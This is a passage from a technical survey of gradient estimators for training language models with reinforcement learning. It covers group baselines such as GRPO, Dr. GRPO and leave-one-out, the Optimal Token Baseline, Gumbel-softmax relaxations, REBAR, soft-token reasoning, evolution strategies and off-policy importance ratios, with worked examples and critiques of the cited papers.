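The *leave-one-out* baseline for a response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so it needs at least two responses per prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues take it from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. The baseline adapts to the difficulty of the prompt, and because the responses are independent of one another, it keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

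GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group of responses and then divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of G responses, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under leave-one-out, the baseline is 0 for the right answer, because the other three rewards are all 0, and 1/3 for each wrong answer. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

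| Reward | Leave-one-out | Reward minus group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 0 (three times) | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

(Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which makes it 0.5 and the GRPO advantages 1.5 and −0.5.)

The leave-one-out advantages are 4/3 times those in the next column. Lambert and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, both show that the ratio is always G/(G − 1). If b is the average of the other rewards, the group mean is (Rᵢ + (G − 1)b)/G, and subtracting it from Rᵢ leaves (G − 1)/G × (Rᵢ − b).

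The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it depends on the response and biases the gradient estimate. But the bias only multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G, which is 3/4 for a group of four. This factor is the same for every prompt, so a larger step size makes up for it.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's division is different because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division gives more weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. If the model answers a question correctly with probability q, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(q(1 − q)). Dividing by it multiplies that question's gradient by about 2 when q is 0.5 and by about 10 when q is 0.01 or 0.99.

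The division therefore changes what training maximises. The expected reward for the question is q, and

∇q / √(q(1 − q)) = ∇(2 arcsin √q)

so in large groups GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √q instead. (This ignores the limits that GRPO, like PPO, places on each update.) *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits the result to an earlier study and notes that statisticians use the same function to give proportions a roughly constant variance. An improvement from 1% to 2% raises this objective by 0.083, and one from 50% to 51% by only 0.020. Under the expected reward the two improvements count equally.

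Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lopsided group more weight than it should have when maximizing expected reward, but its advantages are still smaller on average than those of an evenly split group. In a group of eight with seven right answers and one wrong, GRPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65 and each right one 0.38, an average size of 0.66. In an evenly split group, every advantage has size 1. Only the lone wrong answer gets a larger advantage than it would in an even split. Without the division, the lopsided group's advantages would be smaller still. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, is therefore not quite right to describe the effect as larger advantages for very easy and very hard prompts than for those with a success rate of one half.

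Liu and colleagues found a second distortion. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight that a token gets in a wrong answer of 100. Training therefore suppresses long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short right answers more than long ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer and longer responses during training, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may account for part of the growth. They found the same division in every open-source PPO program they examined, though it is not in PPO's formula, and suspect that it came from pretraining code, where all texts have the same length.

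Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), drops both divisions, which leaves the reward minus the group mean. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing longer without reducing accuracy. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Training took 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

Whether to drop the standard deviation depends partly on which questions one wants to emphasize. Dropping it, as Dr. GRPO does, gives less weight to hard questions that the model answers correctly once in many attempts, and Lambert notes that these may be the ones it should learn most from. Many programs discard groups in which every reward is the same, since their advantages are zero. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are then wrong on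 average, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

### The Optimal Token Baseline

All these baselines estimate the mean reward without using the squared scores that appear in b*. Li and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tried to include them with little extra computation. They noticed that training on long responses often goes well for hundreds of steps, then collapses as the gradient suddenly grows, and they attribute the collapse to variance.

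Their method gives each position t its own baseline B_t. When the only reward comes at the end, the estimate is

ĝ = Σₜ sₜ (R − Bₜ)

Setting the derivative of the variance with respect to B_t to zero gives the condition

E[(R − Bₜ) ‖sₜ‖²] + Σ_{k≠t} E[(R − B_k) s_k · sₜ] = 0

The second part requires the complete score of every token, a vector with billions of entries, so it is impractical to compute. Li and colleagues replace it with the help of two assumptions. They assume that the scores of different tokens in a response point in similar directions, so that the cross terms behave like extra squared scores. They also assume that the squared scores of the tokens still to come add up to about the same total in every response to a prompt, so that these can be left out. The result is

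Bₜ = E[R Wₜ] / E[Wₜ], with Wₜ = ‖s₁‖² + … + ‖sₜ‖²

which has the form of b*, but with a running total of squared token scores as the weight.

The first assumption can't be literally true, because the product s_k · s_t averages to exactly zero, as shown above. Li and colleagues use that fact elsewhere in the derivation. The formula is therefore not optimal in general, despite its name. At θ = 0 in the two-token example, every token has the same squared score, so the weights are equal and the formula returns the mean reward. This gives a variance of 0.094, although 0.0625 is possible. The formula can still be much better than the mean. At p = 0.9 it gives a baseline of 0.09 and a variance of 0.0018, compared with 0.072 for the mean.

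Even the squared scores would take one backward run per token. Li and colleagues instead use the gradient at the logits, the one-hot vector minus the probabilities, whose squared length is

ŵ = 1 − 2π(y) + Σᵢ π(i)²

where y is the sampled token. The forward run has already computed everything in this formula. After "The dog chased", ŵ is 0.18 if the model continues with "cat" and 1.02 if it continues with "ball", the less likely word. For the last layer's matrix, the squared gradient is ŵ times the squared length of the vector that enters the layer, and current models keep that length nearly constant. Li and colleagues assume that the same proportion holds for all the other layers.

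They trained Qwen models on about 17,000 math problems, with 16 responses per problem and up to 8,192 tokens per response. In one setting the model answered directly, and in the other it could write and run Python code over as many as five turns. The table gives the best score each method reached during training when tested on two years of the AIME.

| Method | Direct, 2025 | Direct, 2024 | With Python, 2025 | With Python, 2024 |
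|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 18.5 | 27.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| One weighted baseline per response | 30.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 30.6 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 41.5 |

The direct results come from Qwen3-8B-Base and the others from Qwen2.5-7B. The competing methods all collapsed at some point, while the runs with the token baseline remained stable, including runs with a 14-billion-parameter model and with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. This suggests that Ahmadian and colleagues' view that noise hardly matters for a pretrained model holds for short responses but not for long ones. Weighting each reward by the current token's squared score alone did worse than using the running total. Li and colleagues take this as support for their first assumption, but it shows only that the running total is a better rule in practice.

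They also report that groups of 4 performed as well as groups of 32 and cut the number of tokens generated during training by 66% for direct answers and 68% with Python. Smaller groups matter because generating responses takes the most compute. The comparison covers two group sizes of the same method, so it shows that the token baseline does not need large groups, but not that it would match every other method given 32 responses.

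### Is the token baseline unbiased?

Li and colleagues prove that their baseline adds no bias. The proof is correct for the formula above, because B_t is an average over all possible responses and does not depend on the one sampled. In practice, they compute the baseline from the same group of responses that they train on. They acknowledge that this causes a bias proportional to 1/N for groups of N responses, call it negligible, and compare it to the bias of the group mean.

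The group mean gives each response the same fixed weight in its own baseline, so its bias only multiplies the gradient by a harmless constant. The token baseline gives more weight to responses with larger scores. Suppose a model writes a single token, A with probability 0.9 and B otherwise, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The squared score of B is 81 times that of A. In a group of three As and one B, the B lowers the baseline to 0.036, close to its own reward of 0, and so almost cancels its own advantage. The true slope is 0.09, and the next table gives the average estimate as a share of it.

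| Group size | Group mean | Optimal Token Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 29% |
| 32 | 97% | 93% |

At p = 0.5, the token baseline in a group of four would keep 75% of the gradient, the same as the group mean. The fraction lost therefore varies by prompt, so a larger step size can't correct for it. Over many prompts, the average update points in a different direction from the true gradient because it gives less weight to prompts where the model is nearly certain.

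The squared scores of long responses probably vary less than those of single tokens, which would make the bias smaller. The good results with groups of four suggest that the bias does little harm there. Leaving each response out of its own weighted average would remove the bias entirely.

### Baselines without large groups

Large groups have a less obvious cost. Choi and colleagues consider a batch of B responses in total, with m responses to each prompt. For a given baseline, the variance of the batch's gradient is

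(Σ_w + m Σ_b) / B

where Σ_w measures how much gradients differ between responses to the same prompt and Σ_b how much the average gradient differs between prompts. With B fixed, more responses per prompt mean fewer prompts, and the variance rises. They confirmed this on a 7-billion-parameter model, where eight responses per prompt gave noisier gradients than one. A group baseline has to trade this off against its own accuracy, which improves with m.

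Xu and Ding avoid groups by remembering how well the model has done on each prompt. Their method, SPO, keeps an estimate v of the success rate for every training prompt. When the model answers the prompt again and receives the reward r, the estimate moves part of the way towards r:

v_new = v_old + η (r − v_old)

The step η is larger when the model has changed a lot since its last attempt, because old results are then less informative about the current model. The advantage is r − v_old, and v_old adds no bias because it was fixed before the model wrote the response. SPO then rescales the advantages over the whole batch, not prompt by prompt. On five sets of difficult contest problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.4 points more with SPO than with GRPO. SPO also more often chooses prompts with success rates near one half, so the gain may not come entirely from the baseline. Because the method must collect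 some responses to every prompt before training starts, Choi and colleagues think it takes too much computation for very large sets of prompts.

Their own method, POISE, predicts the baseline from the language model's internal activations, much as MIXER did. A linear regression takes activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, together with measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens. Features of the response improve the prediction, but using them would make the baseline depend on the response. To avoid this, the model writes two responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each is predicted from the features of the other.

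Choi and colleagues tested what happens without this precaution by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with each response's baseline computed from the response itself. The average score on seven tests fell from 50.1% to 40.7%. The model wrote only one response per prompt in this version, which could explain part of the drop. But when it wrote one response per prompt and the baseline used only the prompt's features, the average was 47.5%, so most of the drop probably comes from the bias.

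In the same comparison, PPO with a full value network scored 49.3%, much closer to the best method than PPO came in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues. A value network can therefore work well for language models, but Choi and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles the resources needed for training. On a broader mix of tasks that included code, logic and science, POISE averaged 58.1% with Qwen3-4B. Leave-one-out averaged 56.4% with two responses per prompt, close to the 56.8% that DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, averaged with eight.

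## From 2016: replacing the token with a continuous one, or perturbing the weights

Baselines make the score-function estimate less noisy, but the estimate still uses only the value of the reward. If the grader is a neural network, its derivatives also show how the reward would change if the text changed slightly. To use these derivatives, researchers replace each token with a continuous stand-in, called a *relaxation*, that backpropagation can pass through. This usually makes the estimate less noisy but also wrong on average. Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation by adding the randomness to the weights instead of the tokens.

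### The straight-through estimator

In a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton suggested a shortcut for units that output 0 or 1. The forward run uses the step function, and the backward run replaces its derivative of 0 with 1, as if it were the identity function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville named this the *straight-through estimator* in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). They called it "clearly a biased estimator" and noted that it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but not necessarily for several.

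In the two-token example, let h be 1 for an A and 0 for a B, so that the reward is h₁h₂. Its derivatives with respect to the two tokens are h₂ and h₁, so the straight-through estimate of the slope is h₁ + h₂. At θ = 0 this estimate averages 1, which has the right sign but is four times the true slope of 0.25.

Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying by the derivative of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). In the example this gives the correct average, 0.25, but the version without the factor worked better in their experiments. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers use the same name for both versions. The version with the factor can be derived by approximating the difference in reward between a 1 and a 0 with the derivative of the reward at the sampled value. In the example, the difference and the derivative are equal because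 h₁h₂ is linear in each token.

### Gumbel-softmax

A vocabulary has many entries, so language models need a version for more than two outcomes. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, took the sums of logit and noise from the Gumbel-max trick and replaced the choice of the largest one with a softmax:

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

(Maddison, Mnih and Teh published the same idea around the same time and called it the Concrete distribution.) The result is a *soft token*, a list of positive shares that add up to one. With the noise fixed, the shares are smooth functions of the logits, so the pathwise derivative is no longer zero.

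The temperature τ controls how close the soft token is to a real one. In the earlier example, the sums of logit and noise were 1.524 for "cat", 2.031 for "ball" and 0.467 for "car". "Ball" has the largest share at every temperature, but the size of that share varies:

| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.356 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.332 | 0.552 | 0.116 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.000 |

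As τ approaches 0, the soft token becomes an ordinary sampled token, and its derivative again becomes that of the step function. As τ grows, all the shares move toward equality.

To continue the text, the model represents the soft token with an input vector that averages the vectors in its lookup table, weighted by the shares. At temperature 1, this is 0.332 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.552 times the one for "ball" plus 0.116 times the one for "car". The reward model receives the same mixture, so it must accept mixtures of tokens and share the language model's vocabulary, unless the developers build a translation between the two. A person or a test suite can't grade a sentence that contains such a mixture.

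One can also combine this with the straight-through idea. If h is the real token, written as a one-hot vector, the model uses

h + y − sg(y)

where sg is the stop-gradient function. The value of this expression is h, so the model and the grader read ordinary text, while its derivative is that of the soft token y. The backward run still needs the grader's derivative, so a test suite remains unusable.

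### The bias in the two-token example

With two tokens, the share of A in a soft token is y = σ((θ + g_A − g_B)/τ). At θ = 0 and τ = 1, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its derivative with respect to θ is y(1 − y), which averages 1/6.

The reward is defined only for real text, so someone has to extend it to soft tokens. One extension is y₁y₂, which is 1 for AA and 0 for the other three responses. Its derivative is

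y₁(1 − y₁)y₂ + y₁y₂(1 − y₂)

which averages 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/6. Another extension is y₁²y₂², which gives the same rewards on real text. Its derivative averages 1/9. The true slope is 1/4, so both answers are wrong, and they differ although the two extensions agree about every response that the model can write.

Lowering the temperature reduces the bias and increases the noise:

| Temperature | Average slope with y₁y₂ | Average slope with y₁²y₂² | Variance with y₁y₂ |
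|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.169 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.236 | 0.364 |

REINFORCE has a variance of 0.1875 here without a baseline and 0.0625 with the best constant baseline. The relaxation is much less noisy at temperature 1, but its average is also furthest from the true gradient there. At temperature 0.1 it is nearly correct on average but noisier than REINFORCE without a baseline, because the derivative is close to zero for most noise values and very large for a few.

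The straight-through estimate still depends on the extension, even though the forward run uses real tokens. Suppose the reward model has learned s(y₁)s(y₂), where s(x) = 3x² − 2x³ is the earlier function with zero slope at both tokens. This model gives the right reward for all four responses, but the straight-through estimate is always exactly zero, so it is useless despite having no variance.

A trained reward model is an extension of this kind. It is trained on real text, so its training does not determine how it scores inputs that lie between tokens. The bias may still be tolerable in practice. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the straight-through version to simulations where the state changes by one randomly chosen reaction at a time, and reports that the biased gradients work well for optimisation.

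### Using a relaxation to reduce noise without bias

A relaxation can also serve as a kind of baseline, which keeps the estimate correct on average. *MuProp* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2015), an early example, takes derivatives in a version of the network where each random unit outputs its average, and uses them to reduce noise in the score-function estimate. It did significantly better than the straight-through estimator on some tasks.

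*REBAR* (2017) does this with the Gumbel noise. Let h be the sampled token, R its reward, and c the reward extended to soft tokens. The method uses an ordinary soft token y and a second soft token ỹ, whose noise is drawn from only those values that would have produced h. The estimate is

ĝ = (R(h) − c(ỹ)) × score(h) + ∇c(y) − ∇c(ỹ)

The term c(ỹ) replaces the baseline. It should be close to R(h), so that the difference multiplying the score is small. But c(ỹ) depends on the sampled token, which would bias the estimate without the last two terms. Over all draws, ỹ has the same distribution as y, so the averages of c(ỹ) and c(y) have the same slope. The slope for ỹ has two parts, c(ỹ) × score(h) from the choice of h and ∇c(ỹ) from the noise once h is fixed. The formula subtracts both parts and adds the whole slope back through ∇c(y). The estimate is therefore unbiased at any temperature and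 for any differentiable c, and a poor c only makes it noisier.

Take a single token that is A with probability p = σ(θ), with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, at θ = 0 and τ = 1. The relaxation alone gives an average slope of 1/6. REBAR gives 1/4, which is correct. If both soft tokens share their noise, its variance is 1/48, compared with 1/16 for REINFORCE. (A constant baseline of 0.5 does even better in this tiny case, since the estimate is then always exactly 1/4.)

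REBAR needs a grader that accepts soft tokens. Grathwohl and colleagues removed this requirement in RELAX (2018) by making c a separate neural network and training it to reduce the variance of the estimate, so the grader can be a black box. For a language model, RELAX would add another network to train, much like PPO's value network, and REBAR would need a relaxed response as well as the real one.

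### Backpropagating through a whole response

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied the biased approach to a language model, Qwen3-4B, training it to continue the opening of a film review so that the review became positive. Each continuation had at most 64 tokens. The reward model shared Qwen3-4B's vocabulary because it was a copy of the same network, with a small classifier on top, trained on 5,000 reviews. The loss was the negative reward plus 0.1 times a KL penalty, and backpropagation ran from the loss through the reward model and every generation step to the language model's weights.

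| Method | Reward on test prompts | Reported gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE, soft tokens throughout | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |

The straight-through version earned the highest reward. Nel attributes this to low variance, and gives a proposition that under mild conditions the Gumbel-softmax gradient never has more variance than REINFORCE. Both the table and the two-token example at a temperature of 0.1 contradict this general claim. In the table, the plain relaxation has more than a thousand times the variance of REINFORCE, and Nel reports that its gradients exploded during training. Only the straight-through version has lower variance than REINFORCE, and it is hard to judge how much that helps without knowing the gradient's size and bias.

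The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers one small task and 250 training steps, with 16 responses per step, and reports no repeated runs. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't show how much results would vary between runs. All methods used the same learning rate, and REINFORCE had only a running average as its baseline. The temperature was supposed to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 but had reached only about 1.82 when training stopped, so the experiment provides little evidence about low temperatures.

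The KL divergence makes the result harder to interpret. The straight-through model ended at a divergence of about 10 to 12 from the reference, while the REINFORCE model stayed near zero. If these are the values that entered the loss, the penalty took 1.0 to 1.2 points off the straight-through model's score, more than its entire reward, and REINFORCE did better on the objective that both were trained to maximise. A model that moves so far from the reference may also have learned to score well on the classifier with text that a reader would not like, and the paper doesn't check the text independently.

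Backpropagating through generation also takes memory. Unlike REINFORCE, GRADE has to record the generation itself or recompute it during the backward run, which must go through the steps one at a time in reverse. GRADE also needs a share for every vocabulary entry at every position. With 151,936 entries, a response of 10,000 tokens has about 1.5 billion shares, or 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nel keeps only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and recomputes other values when needed. Training still took about two hours, compared with one for REINFORCE.

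Long outputs are also a problem for the derivative, because the derivative for the first token passes through every later run of the network, and a product of so many factors can easily explode or vanish. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* gives instability and the amount of computation as reasons to avoid backpropagating through many sampling steps in another kind of generative model, which refines its output gradually. Sixty-four tokens is also far fewer than the thousands that a reasoning model writes.

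### Reasoning in soft tokens

In GRADE's plain version, the model trains on soft tokens but writes ordinary ones when people use it. Another group of methods removes this mismatch by letting the model reason in soft tokens both in training and in use, so the soft tokens no longer stand in for ordinary ones. The model still writes its final answer in ordinary tokens, so a program can check it.

In the basic form of this *soft thinking*, the shares are the model's next-token probabilities. The reasoning is then the same every time, so reinforcement learning has no differing attempts to compare. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, proposed adding Gumbel noise. A Gumbel-softmax sample has a well-defined probability density, so one can compute a score for it as for a discrete token. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, instead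 added bell-curve noise to the averaged input vector and trained the model with the score of that noise.

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, argue that noise on the input vector is hard to trace back to the token probabilities, because the vocabulary has far more entries than the vector has dimensions. Many different changes in the probabilities would produce the same change in the vector. They put Gumbel noise on the log-probabilities instead:

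gᵢ′ = log pᵢ + εᵢ

A softmax over the values gᵢ′ gives the soft token. This is the relaxation, and it affects only what the model reads next. The update is a score-function estimate. The method treats the values gᵢ′ as the sampled action and computes their log-density under the current model:

Σᵢ [ −(gᵢ′ − log pᵢ) − exp(−(gᵢ′ − log pᵢ)) ]

With gᵢ′ fixed, the derivative of its log density with respect to log pᵢ is 1 − exp(−εᵢ). Its mean is zero, as the mean of a score function always is. Training multiplies this derivative by the GRPO advantage of the whole response. Zheng and colleagues call this the Gumbel reparameterisation trick, which is confusing because reparameterisation usually means the pathwise derivative. The update contains no derivative of the reward and treats the soft tokens from the sampled response as constants, so the estimate doesn't have the bias of GRADE.

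It can be noisier than the discrete version because every vocabulary entry has its own noise value, including entries that hardly affect the soft token. For "The dog chased" with three possible tokens, the squared length of the score at the logits averages 2.5, compared with 0.5 for sampling one token.

Zheng and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the models and five sets of mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy on a single attempt (*pass@1*) by 0.13 points compared with GRPO on ordinary tokens, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (*pass@32*) by 2.19 points. The first difference is negligible, so the evidence for the method is the improvement in *pass@32*.

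Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, sample soft tokens in the same way but update them differently. For the ordinary tokens in a response, the update is REINFORCE with a group advantage A. For a soft token with shares y, they maximise

A × Σᵢ yᵢ log π(i)

If y were one-hot, this would be the usual surrogate loss with the sign reversed. Its gradient with respect to the logits is A × (y − π), where y holds the shares and π the probabilities. The factor y − π differs from the true score, which is the gradient of the log-density of y. For two tokens with equal probabilities at temperature 1, it is half the true score, which a larger step size would fix, but in general the two are not proportional. At temperature 0.5, the paper's setting for its largest model, a token with probability 0.8 in a two-token vocabulary has an average share of about 0.77, so y − π does not average to zero as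 a true score would. LEPO is therefore a score-function method for the ordinary tokens and an approximation to one for the soft tokens.

Zhou and colleagues trained three models on 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six sets. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32.

| Model | GRPO | Bell-curve noise (Butt and colleagues) | LEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 / 67.6 | 43.3 / 62.3 | 45.3 / 69.5 |
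| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.6 / 62.7 | 30.5 / 54.8 | 36.1 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 / 58.2 | 27.0 / 55.1 | 29.8 / 60.9 |

Letting the GRPO model reason in soft tokens without retraining hardly changed its scores, so the gain comes from LEPO's training. But LEPO's temperature and number of soft tokens were chosen by testing up to 25 combinations on MATH500, one of the six test sets, and GRPO has no such settings to tune. The best number of soft tokens was also small, 64 for the Qwen models and 32 for the Llama model, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The remaining tokens were ordinary ones, so ordinary REINFORCE probably did much of the training.

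It is also uncertain whether a model uses the content of continuous thoughts. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to play chess with continuous thoughts that were vectors from the network's last layer, not mixtures of tokens. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing the thoughts with one fixed vector or with random noise of the same size made no measurable difference before or after this training, so the gain was in the weights and did not depend on what the thoughts contained. The same test on soft tokens would show whether they behave differently.

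### Random weights instead of random tokens

The score-function identity works for any random quantity with a smooth probability, and tokens are only one choice. *Evolution strategies* apply it to the weights. In each step, a computer makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise to each copy's weights:

w = θ + σε

where ε has one independent bell-curve value per weight and σ is a small number. The copies answer questions, a grader scores them, and the model's weights move towards the copies that did well.

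Let R(w) be the reward of the copy with weights w. The objective is now the average reward over the copies, E[R(w)]. The log-density of w is

−‖w − θ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

and its gradient with respect to θ, with w held fixed, is (w − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. This is the score, so

∇E[R(w)] = E[R(w) × ε/σ]

The estimate averages each copy's reward times its noise. It needs no derivative of the network, the tokens or the reward, so it needs no backpropagation.

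The model can even use greedy decoding, which made J jump from 0 to 1 at θ = 0 in the two-token example. If the weight is θ + ε, the average reward is the probability that θ + ε is above 0, which is a smooth function of θ with a slope of about 0.4 at θ = 0. The random weights smooth out the jump, as random tokens do in REINFORCE. But the objective is slightly different, since training now maximises the average reward of models with nearby weights instead of the reward of the model itself.

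The noise in evolution strategies grows with the number of weights instead of the length of the response. In the earlier example where only the first of T tokens affects the reward, REINFORCE has a variance of about 125 for a thousand tokens. With greedy decoding and one random weight with σ = 1, the evolution strategy has a variance of 0.34 for any T, because the whole response depends on a single draw. But every extra weight needs its own draw, which adds noise even if the weight doesn't affect the text. REINFORCE gives such a weight a gradient of exactly zero, while the evolution strategy's estimate for it has a variance of 0.5 without a baseline.

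This looks like a bad exchange for a model with billions of weights. If the reward were a linear function of 7 billion weights, the true gradient and an estimate from 30 copies would be almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.00007 between them. Earlier work used 10,000 copies or more for models with at most a few million weights.

### Results with evolution strategies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless trained all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies. They turned the copies' rewards into advantages the way GRPO does. To save memory, they stored only each copy's random seed and regenerated the noise layer by layer. Every copy used greedy decoding, so all differences in reward came from the weights.

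Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. All methods were allowed to evaluate the same number of training samples. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the seven models and the average gain for all seven.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
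| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Average gain, all seven | | 17.9 | 21.4 | 36.4 |

Evolution strategies used the same settings for every model, while PPO and GRPO had theirs tuned separately for each.

In a second task, which rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for short answers, GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies did not, even without a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that weights that produce an exploit rarely have neighbours that also score well, so averaging the reward over those neighbours lowers the exploit's score.

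Why 30 copies are enough is an open question. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may depend on only a few directions in the space of weights, so random movement in all the others would do little harm to the reward. This fits the finding in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) that pretraining, which has to build the model's abilities from nothing, does need large populations of copies.

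The size of the advantage over GRPO is also uncertain, because most of the evidence came from one task. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, report that the two methods reach similar accuracy but change the weights in different ways.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim in *Beyond the Best Guess*, a follow-up from the laboratory where most of Qiu's co-authors work. They trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and counted how many problems each solved in up to 128 attempts. On school arithmetic, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, the two methods were typically level with two, and models trained with evolution strategies solved more with any larger number. The next table compares the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained by each method. The reinforcement-learning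 columns show the version that Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO.

| Test | Newly solved, reinforcement learning | Newly solved, evolution strategies | No longer solved, reinforcement learning | No longer solved, evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| Olympiad Bench | 33 | 56 | 49 | 15 |
| Minerva | 16 | 22 | 40 | 6 |

Reinforcement learning lost more problems than it gained on all three tests, while evolution strategies gained more than they lost. These comparisons use published models from other groups, so differences in training besides the algorithm may explain part of the gap. On school arithmetic, though, the same laboratory trained both kinds of model and found the same pattern. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that evolution strategies reach higher accuracy over many attempts than GRPO does, and suggests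 using the two methods one after the other.

The random movement may still damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure, since nothing in the estimate keeps the irrelevant weights in place. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that this happens in continued training, and criticises Qiu and colleagues for not examining it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* disputes the explanation and attributes the earlier losses to overfitting on the training problems. It finds that with suitable settings, models keep most of their other abilities even when their weights move far.

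## From 2017: when the sampler is not the model being trained

The score-function identity averages over responses that the current model writes. In practice, most training responses come from a slightly different distribution.

Some responses are *stale*, meaning an older version of the weights produced them. Developers often split a large batch into parts and take one gradient step on each. The first step changes the weights, so the later parts come from an outdated model. Asynchronous systems let the sampler keep generating tokens while the trainer updates the weights, so one long response can contain tokens from several versions of the model. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that some coding tasks finish in minutes while others can last days.

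Even when responses are fresh, the sampler doesn't quite match the model being trained, because two different programs run the model. An inference engine such as vLLM writes the text quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron computes the gradients. With identical weights, the two still give slightly different probabilities. Computers round after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In one four-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. Many developers also *quantise* the sampler, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory, which widens the gap. Engineers can bring the two engines' probabilities closer together, usually with some loss of speed, but that doesn't correct the mismatch caused by stale responses.

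Training on responses from a different distribution is known as *off-policy* training.

### One ratio for the whole response

Let μ be the distribution that the sampler draws from, and π_θ the model as the training engine computes it. Multiplying and dividing each term of the exact gradient by μ gives

∇J = Σ_y μ(y | x) × w(y) R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x), with w(y) = π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x)

This is an average over the sampler's responses, so the batch average of the importance ratio w times reward times score is an unbiased estimate of ∇J. Computing w requires the probabilities the sampler used, so the inference engine has to record them. The sampler must also be able to produce every response that the model could, which it can't do if it discards unlikely tokens.

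In the two-token example at θ = 0, suppose the sampler writes each A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Then 36% of the responses are AA, and reward times score averages 0.36, but the true slope is 0.25. The ratio for AA is 0.25/0.36 = 0.694, and multiplying by it brings the average back to 0.25.

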